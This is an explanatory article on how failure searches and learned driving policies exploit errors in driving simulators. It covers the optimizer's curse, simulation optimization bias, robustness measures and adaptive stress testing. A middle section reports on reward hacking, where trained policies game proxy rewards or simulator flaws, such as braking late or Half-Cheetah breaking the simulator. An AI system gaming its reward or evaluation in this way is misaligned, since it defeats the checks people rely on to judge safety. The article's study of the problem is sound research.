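# How failure searches and learned driving policies exploit errors in driving simulators

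## How does simulated driving become safety evidence, and where can a simulator be wrong?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Companies that build these systems test them on public roads and closed tracks, and do much of the testing in driving simulators. A driving simulator is a program that models a stretch of road, its traffic, the data a car's sensors would collect there and how the car would move.

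Road testing alone cannot show whether a driving system is safe enough. Fatal crashes are so rare that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometers to show with statistical confidence that the system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026). After a software change, the developer may have to test again. In a simulator, the developer can repeat the same near-collision on many computers at once without putting anyone at risk.

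Regulators accept simulated driving as part of the evidence for safety. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and their virtual testing tools must meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In October, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.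 The scheme does not cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, according to its scope statement (ISO, 2026), so these have to be checked separately.

The simplest simulated evidence resembles a driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) put Autoware, an open-source driving system, through a simulated licensing test with a pass or fail for each scenario. Autoware failed to respond properly in eight kinds of situation, including a person crossing the street where there was no crosswalk. Using these results as safety evidence means inferring that the system would pass or fail in the corresponding situations on the road as it did in the simulator. That inference can fail because the simulator differs from the real world in many small ways.

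### One pedestrian, from scene to verdict

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses only three numbers to describe a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car: the target speed of the ego vehicle (the simulated car under test), the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk, and the walking speed. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a variant in which the car turns right at an intersection and the pedestrian hesitates partway across. They ran it first in a simulator and then on a Californian test track, with a real Lincoln sedan and a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform.

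The simulator advances in short time steps. At each step it produces sensor data, the driving software responds with steering and braking, and the car moves. This is called closed-loop simulation because the car's movement changes the sensor data that the software receives next. Open-loop testing only plays back a recording. In nuPlan, a benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*, the open-loop score measures how close the planned path comes to the one a human driver took, and a bad plan never leads to a crash.

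The simulation loop starts from a scene, which specifies the map, the road surface, the weather and everyone's starting position. Fremont and colleagues built theirs from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs of the test track, and included bumps and cracks in the road. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. A small shift in the car's path can determine whether a test ends in a collision or a near miss.

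Next, the simulator has to produce what the sensors would record, usually camera images and the cloud of distance points from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. Simulated point clouds can be thinner than real ones, so the software may miss a pedestrian whom a real sensor would have picked up, and the simulator's error then causes a crash. Many fast simulators skip the sensors and give the planner the pedestrian's exact position. Exact data that a real car's sensors could not supply are called privileged information, and using them hides failures caused by missed detections. In the one actual collision on the track, the driving software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, which no simulator that supplies exact positions can reproduce.

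Perception software then picks out the pedestrian from the sensor data, and planning software chooses a path and a speed. In many newer systems, a learned policy does some or all of this work. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns the vehicle's observations into driving actions. Perception and planning belong to the system under test, so the simulator does not model them, but running them in simulation can change their timing. In tests by Fremont and colleagues, the software ran on different hardware in the car and in the simulation. When they repeated identical simulations five times, the car's path varied, although the simulator itself was deterministic. If the software responds 0.2 seconds sooner in simulation than in the vehicle, a simulated car at 50 km/h begins to brake almost three meters earlier and may stop short of a pedestrian whom the real car would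 hit.

A simulator can also be wrong about how the car moves. Simple simulators use a kinematic bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel and computes its path from geometry, with no tire forces. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers, one of whom had left out a tire model and reported that cornering and hard braking were unrealistic at higher speeds. Suppose a simulated car can always brake at 8 m/s², but a wet road allows only 5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in about 12 meters, while a real car on the wet road needs about 19. If a pedestrian is 15 meters ahead, the car passes the simulated test but would hit the pedestrian on the real road.

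Simulators also have to model pedestrians. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, the built-in controller takes a destination and a maximum speed and walks the pedestrian there, with some simple avoidance of nearby objects. It doesn't model how a person decides to cross. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, replaced this controller with one that reproduces human perception and hesitation. The pedestrians then chose gaps in traffic more realistically, and the cars slowed more smoothly. A car's results in tests with the built-in controller therefore partly reflect how that controller moves pedestrians.

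The result also depends on how the simulator moves other cars, such as one close behind the ego vehicle. Log replay moves that car exactly as a real one moved in a recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a simulated car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for the pedestrian and the recorded driver had no reason to slow down, the replayed car hits it from behind. An IDM car will usually brake in time, perhaps more dependably than a person would. Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, describe the same two biases in general terms: replayed traffic makes road users seem more aggressive than they are, and rule-based traffic is too accommodating. In nuPlan, cars can follow the IDM, but pedestrians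 and cyclists always replay the log because their behavior is hard to model. A pedestrian who stood at the curb in the recording stays there even if the ego vehicle slows so much that a real person would step out.

The last step is the oracle, the check that labels a simulated run as pass or fail. Fremont and colleagues required more than 2.5 meters between the center of the car and the center of the pedestrian at every moment. Their car's front bumper was 2.1 meters from its center, and its side was 0.95 meters from it. A pedestrian 2.4 meters from the car's center could be 30 centimeters from the bumper or almost a meter and a half from the door, and the oracle counts both as failures. An oracle can also pass a run in which the car hits the pedestrian. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such collisions, which the simulators' own collision detectors miss.

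These errors are called simulator artifacts, which are features of a simulation that come from how the simulator was built and have no counterpart on the road. They can affect the sensor data, the car's motion, the behavior of other road users, the timing or the scoring. An artifact damages safety evidence only if it changes a test's verdict, and how odd the image looks is a poor guide to whether it will. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a camera recording with a similar simulation and mark differences in the road markings and vehicles, but say the effect on test verdicts needs separate investigation. Perception has also received more study than traffic behavior. Of the 235 studies they cover, 84 deal only with perception and 15 only with traffic behavior.

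More detailed simulation takes more computing time. For the pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues compared a low-fidelity simulator with a high-fidelity one, CARLA. The low-fidelity simulator used exact obstacle positions and a bicycle model of the vehicle's motion, while CARLA used simulated LiDAR and rigid-body physics. The low-fidelity test ran 1.8 times as fast. But adding detail to one stage doesn't correct errors in another. For example, a photorealistic street can still contain pedestrians who never decide whether to cross.

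### Searching, training and estimating

Developers use the loop for three purposes, and each supports a different kind of claim.

The most direct method is falsification, an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,294 variants of their crossing, and 2% of them violated the distance rule. One genuine collision is a counterexample to the claim that the car always keeps its distance, and it gives the engineers something to repair. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the result depends on which scenarios were searched. Even a successful search may reveal little about the range of possible failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such methods tend to converge on a single failure, such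 as the most likely or the most severe.

Developers also train policies in simulation, often by reinforcement learning, in which a policy drives by trial and error, receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and changes to collect more reward. Researchers rely on simulators for most of this practice because the early attempts go badly wrong. Training a policy is not in itself evidence that it is safe. Its simulated score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for safety on the road. If the developer tests the policy in the simulator that trained it, the simulator's errors affect both how the policy drives and how its safety is assessed.

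A regulator deciding whether to approve a vehicle wants to know how often it will fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls failure-probability estimation important for acceptance and certification. The estimate combines how often each situation arises on the road with how likely the system is to fail in it, so a crash in a common situation counts far more than one in a very rare arrangement of cars. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) uses a related quantity, the probability of failure per scenario, and lists the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims as an open question.

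### Four ways a verdict can turn out

A simulated test ends in a pass or a fail, and either verdict can be right or wrong about the corresponding real situation, which gives four outcomes. The table sorts the 23 track runs of Fremont and colleagues by what the simulator had predicted and what the real car did.

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator reports a failure** | Real failure found: 5 | Spurious failure: 3 |
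| **Simulator reports a pass** | Missed failure: 1 | Correct pass: 14 |

These counts don't give a general error rate for simulators, because the 23 runs repeat only seven test cases, which the researchers picked by hand. Whether a simulated failure counts as "spurious" also depends on which track run it is compared with. One test case ended in a collision on its first track run but passed on its fourth, when the dummy never came closer than 6.19 meters to the car's center. Both cases that failed in simulation also failed at least once on the track, so neither failure was spurious when all the track runs of a case are considered together. Some of the variation between track runs arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ran out. That variation is a less convincing explanation for the missed failure, in which the car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian in simulation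 but came within 1.94 meters on the track.

A spurious failure wastes effort because engineers look for a defect that the driving software doesn't have, and the false signal may lead the search to more crashes of the same kind. It can also lead engineers to change software that didn't need fixing. Wang and colleagues warn that tuning a car against pedestrians with exaggerated behavior may make it overly conservative, and a car that brakes unnecessarily endangers whoever is following it.

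A missed failure is worse than a false alarm because the defect stays in the software and the run enters the safety case as a pass, so an unsafe vehicle can reach the road with evidence in its favor. Sorokin and colleagues therefore send a scenario to the high-fidelity simulator when their model predicts that their two simulators may disagree. Engineers are unlikely to notice a missed failure beforehand, since they investigate failures and have little reason to examine one pass among thousands. Checking passes on a track is also slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up their one scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs.

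## Why does optimization find a simulator's errors?

When a developer averages results over randomly chosen test scenarios, simulator errors that make the car look safer partly cancel those that make it look less safe. Failure searches and policy training instead try many candidate scenarios or policies and keep the ones with the most extreme simulated results. A result can be extreme because the candidate really is unusual or because the simulator is wrong about it. The candidates that are kept therefore tend to be ones whose results the simulator exaggerates, even if it has no bias overall.

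### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 driving policies in simulation. Each has a true quality, meaning how well it would drive on the road, and the simulator adds an error:

simulated score = true quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 simulated scores averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

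On average, the winning policy's score of 4.6 consists of 2.3 of true quality and 2.3 of error, although the average error across all 1,000 policies is zero. Quality and error have the same distribution here, and the developer sees only their sum, so a high score gives no reason to think that one contributed more than the other. If their spreads differ, the error's average share of the score is the error variance divided by the total variance.

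The search has still helped, since a policy with a quality of 2.3 is far better than a typical one. But a developer who expects it to perform at 4.6 on the road will be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and all of it is error. Their paper cites earlier related work, including a 1971 article on bidding in high-risk situations and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects.

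In robot learning, the corresponding term is simulation optimization bias. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) warn in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* that a policy search on even a slightly faulty simulator can easily maximize this bias, and that the resulting behavior can damage the robot. Their training method estimates the bias to decide when to stop training.

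Statisticians can also correct the scores afterward. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which in effect pulls each estimate toward the average by an amount that depends on how unreliable that estimate is. In the example above, halving every score would give the right expectation for each policy. But to know that half is the right amount, the developer has to know how large the simulator's errors are, which requires results from real vehicles.

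Normally distributed errors are a mild case because very large ones almost never occur. A driving simulator may instead be accurate in ordinary traffic but badly wrong in a few situations. Suppose it is exactly right about 99% of policies, and its errors on the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of the errors across all policies is still 1, so by that measure the simulator is as accurate as before. But among 1,000 policies, about ten have large errors, and one of those ten usually wins. The table gives average results for the winning policy.

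| Policies compared | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: true quality | Rare large errors: score | Rare large errors: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 15 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a larger search keeps finding better policies. With rare large errors, expanding the search from 100 policies to 1,000 triples the top simulated score, which looks like progress if the developer checks only simulated scores. But the policy with that score performs much worse on the road than the one selected from 100.

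### Policy searches and failure searches

The same calculation applies to a failure search with the sign reversed, because the search looks for the lowest safety margin instead of the highest score. Suppose the search tests one driving system in 1,000 scenarios, and a margin below zero is a failure. Let the average scenario have a true margin of 4, and keep the normal errors from the first example. The lowest simulated margin is then 4 − 4.6 = −0.6 on average, so the search reports a failure. The true margin in that scenario is 4 − 2.3 = 1.7 on average, and the real car would nearly always pass.

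Policy training selects for simulator errors that make dangerous driving look safe, while a failure search selects for errors that make safe driving look dangerous. For example, if simulated brakes work as well on a wet road as on a dry one, a policy that brakes late reaches its destination sooner without being penalized. A failure search can instead find crashes in which a replayed car hits the ego vehicle from behind because the replayed car cannot slow down.

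These biases don't cancel when a developer trains a policy in a simulator and then runs a failure search in the same simulator. The simulated brakes that let the policy earn reward by braking late during training also make late braking look safe during the search. The developer may end up with a list of spurious rear-end collisions and no sign that the policy brakes too late.

### Robots that worked only in simulation

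Roboticists ran into this problem in the 1990s, when some began to produce robot controllers by artificial evolution. A program tests a population of controllers, recombines and alters those with the best scores, and repeats. Thousands of tests on a real robot take too long, so roboticists had to do most of the testing in simulation. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones.

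Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimeters across. They built a simulation from measurements of the real robot, evolved small neural networks in the simulation to control it, and then loaded the networks onto the real robot. The simulated sensors and motors had no random noise in some runs, about as much as the real robot in others, and twice as much in the rest. Each run made 1,000 evaluations.

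One task was to drive fast and straight around a walled square containing four cylinders. A controller from a noise-free run scored well by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the arena indefinitely. The real robot never responded in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not settle into the circuit. The controller was also blind to obstacles on one side, which had little effect on its score in simulation but led the real robot to run into things.

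Too much simulated noise led to a different failure. One controller, evolved with doubled noise, steered toward a lamp almost perfectly in simulation. Its light sensors, one on each side, each drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the sensors received too little light to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

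The researchers scored how closely each real robot's behavior matched the simulation. With realistic noise, the average scores were 8 out of 10 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for finding the light. In the other conditions, the averages ranged from 5.4 to 6.8. The scores are subjective and each average covers only five runs, so the exact differences are weak evidence. The two failures are stronger evidence, because the researchers could trace each to a specific feature of the simulation. But none of the controllers behaved completely differently on the real robot, so Brooks's "near certainty" was too pessimistic for a robot this simple.

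*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explains how a controller can succeed despite an inaccurate simulator. In any simulation, the builders model some features on the real world and have to fill in others arbitrarily so that the program will run. A controller that depends on the arbitrary features will probably fail on a real robot. It should work if it depends only on the modeled features and can tolerate small inaccuracies in them, however crude the rest of the simulation is.

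Jakobi tried this with two deliberately minimal simulations. In one, controllers evolved to perform a simple memory task. In the other, they learned to tell a triangle from a square by camera and steer toward the triangle. The controllers that scored reliably in simulation also worked on the real robots. The method varied the unreliable features at random, which forced controllers to ignore them. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) identifies this approach as a forerunner of domain randomization.

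### When reality reverses the ranking

So far, each candidate's error has been independent of the others, but many simulator errors are systematic. If the simulated brakes are too strong, every policy that brakes late benefits, and one that brakes slightly later benefits slightly more. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps that raise its score, so it can keep making the policy brake later. It may reach a much larger error than a random sample of policies would contain.

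Goodhart's law is the general observation that optimizing a proxy tends to spoil it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned a version of it into a formal definition for reinforcement learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a parallel definition for errors in a simulator. Both definitions compare two policies, A and B, by their expected total reward.

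| | What is wrong | When the definition applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward function, which scores what happens | Some A is better than B by the true reward, but worse by the proxy reward |
| Model exploitation | The transition model, which determines what happens next | Some A is better than B in the real environment, but worse in the simulated one |

A scoring rule with no penalty for tailgating belongs in the first row, and brakes that are too strong belong in the second. In the earlier wet-road example, a car at 50 km/h stops in 12 meters in simulation but needs 19 on the road. Suppose policy A starts braking 22 meters before a crosswalk and policy B starts 15 meters before it. In simulation, both stop in time, and B scores higher because it loses less time. On the wet road, A still stops in time, but B slides four meters into the crosswalk. The simulator is exploitable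 because its ranking of the two policies is the reverse of the real one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains at least one policy together with every slight variation of it. We can picture the policies as points on a map. At each point, the simulated score and the real score each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these two directions differ at all, a short step in some other direction raises one score and lowers the other. The policies at the two ends of that step form a reversed pair.

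A simulator avoids this only if the two directions agree everywhere, in which case it ranks all policies in the same order as their real-world performance. (The proof excludes the case where every policy gets the same score.) A simulator can meet this condition for some policies without being accurate. In a small example from the paper, the researchers made 30% of every transition random in a three-state environment. This changed the expected rewards but not the order of the policies they compared. Perfect agreement would be very unlikely in a driving simulator with many unrelated errors.

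Discarding the bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose performance is within a small distance of the best. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, which real driving doesn't have. It also assumes that a policy can change its action in one state without affecting the others, but a neural network uses the same weights in every situation. The argument about directions still applies to the network's weights. If a small change in the weights would raise the simulated score and lower the real one, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

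A developer might instead compare a short list of finished policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, has at least one imperfect but safe proxy reward, meaning one that never reverses the true order of two policies. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms, which gives it eight policies. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, although it produces some ties. But a proxy that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

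The 2026 paper shows that the corresponding guarantee fails for simulators. It gives a counterexample with three policies, in which one collects the full reward in every state, one collects nothing in any state, and one falls in between. Every possible simulator, however wrong, ranks these three correctly, so no simulator ranks them differently from reality and is still safe. The shortness of a list therefore guarantees nothing by itself, and the developer has to check the particular policies on it. Short lists are not always exploitable, though, since exploitation never occurs in this example.

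### How large the error can get

A reversed ranking matters little if the two policies are almost equally good. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated value can be from its real one. Suppose the reward at each time step lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that the total can never exceed a number h. This h is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead matter. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, whatever the current state and action. If the reward function is correct, the original lemma limits the error in a policy's value to

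h(h − 1)δ

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved this to

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

and constructed a pair of environments in which the error is exactly that large, so no better general bound is possible.

A horizon of 100 steps covers ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second, and the highest possible value is 100. If δ is 0.001, the original bound on the error is 9.9 and the improved one is 9.0. If δ is 0.01, the original bound is 99, which is almost useless because the value can't exceed 100, and the improved one is about 50. A simulator that is 99% right at every step can therefore misjudge the total value by about half of its maximum. Small errors add up because each step starts where the previous one ended. After 100 steps, the simulated and real distributions of outcomes may overlap by only 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

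Optimization doubles the possible error because the simulator may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that training selects. Lobel and Parr show that the selected policy can therefore fall short of the best one by up to twice the bound, or 18 points out of 100 when δ is 0.001. By the same reasoning, if the simulated values of two policies on a short list differ by more than twice the bound, their order is correct.

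*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the improved bound to calculate a "safe horizon". The developer chooses a tolerance ε, and a reversal counts only if one policy scores more than ε higher than the other in the simulator but more than ε lower in reality. No such reversal exists if the effective horizon is shorter than about √(ε/δ). With δ at 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is about 32 steps, or just over three seconds of driving. Planning twice as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a simulator with a quarter of the error.

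For driving, the result is more useful for understanding how errors grow than for certifying a simulator. To find δ, a developer would have to know the real probabilities in every state, including those just before a crash, where data are scarcest. A tiny physical error can also make δ large. If a simulator without randomness puts the car one millimeter from where the real car would be, the two predictions don't overlap and δ is 1, its maximum. The bound then allows almost any error, although the millimeter would rarely change the outcome of a test.

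### Whether training gets there

None of these theorems shows that training will reach a reversed pair. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any such pair exists, because nobody can predict well which policies reinforcement learning will pass through. They describe this definition as conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization. According to the 2026 paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a serious safety concern.

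*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than a base policy the developer already had. One example uses typical human driving as the base. This comparison is closer to what a regulator needs to know. A policy that exploits an error in the simulated brakes to gain half a second, and is still safer than a human driver, would count as exploitation under the 2026 definition but not as reward hacking under the 2024 one.

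Experiments suggest that harm is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Pan and others trained policies on imperfect proxy rewards, and reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings. The proxies were flawed by design, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often an ordinary driving simulator would cause problems.

The effect of errors also depends on their size relative to the real differences between candidates. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), Smith and Winkler recalculated their examples and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. In the example with 1,000 policies, if the error's standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, error makes up only 1% of the winning score. A rough simulator can therefore separate terrible policies from decent ones.

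That protection tends to weaken as training goes on. Once training has removed the obvious mistakes, the remaining policies may differ little in true quality, while the simulator's errors are as large as before. The change can also be sudden, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues where the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. They also cite a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, which learned a cartwheeling motion that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A road test of an early version would not have revealed either problem.

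## How does an automated search find failures, and why are many of them unavoidable crashes?

A failure search needs a measure of how close a safe run came to a crash. Pass-or-fail results do little to guide the search, because a well-developed driving system passes almost every run. Falsification tools therefore compute a number called robustness, which measures how far a run was from breaking a requirement, and look for scenarios that lower it.

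Many of the crashes that automated searches find are no use to engineers, even when the simulator is working properly. For example, a pedestrian can walk into the side of the ego vehicle while it is stopped. The vehicle can't avoid this crash, and the crash reveals no defect in it, but the crash isn't spurious because it could also happen on a real road. A crash is both unavoidable and spurious if it depends on something only a simulated road user would do, such as never braking for the car ahead.

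### From a requirement to a search

The developer first decides what the search may change and within what limits. *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) tested adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed unless the car ahead gets too close. The search could change how hard the lead car accelerated at first and how hard it braked afterward, each between 0 and 3 m/s².

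The developer then writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The requirement might be that the gap to the car ahead is always above zero. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) sets out the standard rules for turning such a requirement into a number, called its robustness. At each moment, the value of the condition "the gap is above zero" is the gap. "Always" takes the lowest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the highest. The requirement's robustness is therefore the smallest gap in the run. The run passes if this number is positive and fails if it is negative.

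After each run, an optimizer chooses new scenario parameters and the simulator runs again. Because robustness is calculated as a minimum, it is a jagged function of the parameters, so most tools use optimizers that don't need derivatives, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones. Genetic algorithms, for example, evolve scenarios much as roboticists evolved controllers in the 1990s, while Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past runs and uses it to choose the next scenario.

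Ramezani and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of their two numbers to map the space an optimizer would have to search. In one run, the lead car accelerated hard and then braked hard. The gap had grown so large that the ego vehicle was holding its set speed. It began to slow down too late and hit the lead car after about 22 seconds.

The researchers required the gap to always exceed the distance the ego vehicle would need to avoid a collision if the lead car braked. That distance is about 37 meters when both cars are traveling at 30 m/s. The run broke this rule after about 14 seconds, so by the researchers' formula the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash until then. The rule is stricter than requiring no contact, which makes failures easier to find, but a run can break it without a collision.

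### One bad frame

Suppose a simulator records the gap to the car ahead six times in a run, as 12, 9, 6, 4, 3 and 5 meters. The robustness is the smallest gap, 3. If the smallest gap drops to 1 meter when the lead car brakes harder, the optimizer will try even harder braking.

Suppose a position error puts the lead car seven meters too close in the third frame only. The recorded gap is −1, as if the cars overlapped, and the robustness of the run is also −1. The search reports a failure even though the cars never came within three meters of each other. Such faults can be in the simulator itself. *DriveFuzz* (2022) lists 34 critical bugs, three of which were in the CARLA simulator.

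Averaging over the frames might seem to solve this. The table compares several ways of combining the gaps, in meters.

| Method | Clean run: 12, 9, 6, 4, 3, 5 | One bad frame: 12, 9, −1, 4, 3, 5 | Real crash: 12, 9, 6, 3, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain average | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Average only if no frame is negative | 6.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 6.4 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
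| Minimum, ignoring single negative frames | 4 | 4 | −1 |

With a plain average, the run with the bad frame passes, but so does the real crash. Ramezani and colleagues tested a measure that avoids passing the crash by averaging only when every frame meets the requirement, but a single bad frame is then still enough to fail a run.

The measure that Mehdipour and colleagues propose first rescales the gaps, then takes a geometric mean if every frame is positive. Otherwise it adds up only the negative values and divides by the total number of frames. The table uses 20 meters as the largest possible gap and converts the results back to the original scale. They prove that the measure's sign always matches the minimum's, so the bad frame still produces a failure, but a smaller one. In a run of 300 frames, one frame at −1 would score −0.003, while a crash in which the cars overlap for 20 frames would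 score −0.067. An engineer could use the size to decide which failures to check for glitches. This doesn't work if the simulator stops at first contact, because a real crash then also has only one negative frame.

The last row changes the requirement instead of the averaging. It takes the larger gap in each pair of neighboring frames, then the smallest of those values. In temporal logic, this means that at every frame, the gap must be above zero in that frame or the next. This removes the false failure and keeps the real one. However, it would miss a real contact that lasted only one frame, and it would still count an error that lasted two frames as a crash.

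Averaging is more useful for guiding the search. When the lead car in the cruise-control test kept accelerating away, the smallest gap was always the initial one. The minimum was therefore the same for many parameter values and gave an optimizer no direction to follow, whereas the average changed. But Lidén Eddeland tested another alternative on benchmarks in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* and found that the better measure depended on both the model and the requirement.

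### Looking for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to reach a failure, so it accounts for how likely a scenario is, which robustness does not measure. Lee (2018) presents the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and applies it mainly to an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time. At each step an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Here the agent is the tester, and the driving system is part of the environment. An action sets everything that would otherwise be random, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. Reinforcement learning can then train the tester. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures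 in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the reward in its basic form:

- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- minus infinity if time runs out without one
- the logarithm of the action's probability at every other step

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable run that ends in failure has the highest total. For example, a crash that requires three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9. The tester ranks it above a crash that requires two disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 100, which scores −9.2.

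*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car followed a version of the IDM that treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the curb. The researchers replaced the infinite penalty with one of 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each meter between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so that the tester could learn from early attempts to bring the two closer together. At each earlier step, the tester lost more points the further its action was from average behavior.

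The researchers ran three versions of the scenario and found a collision in each. In one, the pedestrian started farther back and simply walked into the road. The car had ignored the pedestrian until then, so it reacted too late. This is a real defect, and the researchers suggest making the car look beyond the curb. The best run of this version scored −1.7. In the other two versions, the researchers blamed the pedestrian and saw nothing to fix in the car. Their best runs scored −62 and −52.

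These scores help explain why the method returns unavoidable crashes. A run without a crash loses at least 10,000 points, while the contrived crashes lose about 60, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the car could have avoided the crash. If the car has a defect that ordinary behavior exposes, the search can find it with only a small penalty. If it doesn't, the search still scores far higher by steering a pedestrian into the car than by reporting no failure.

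The probabilities are meant to discourage absurd behavior, but they can do so only if the pedestrian model makes that behavior unlikely. In this model, the average pedestrian keeps walking in a straight line at the same speed, and the probability of any change doesn't depend on where the car is. Walking into the side of a moving car is therefore as likely as walking the same path on an empty street. Koren and colleagues note that a realistic model could account for the vehicle's position and the pedestrian's attention.

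### Changing the reward

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) also found that the method keeps returning the same type of failure. Once the search has found a high-scoring crash, small variations on it score almost as well, and the reward includes no bonus for finding a different type.

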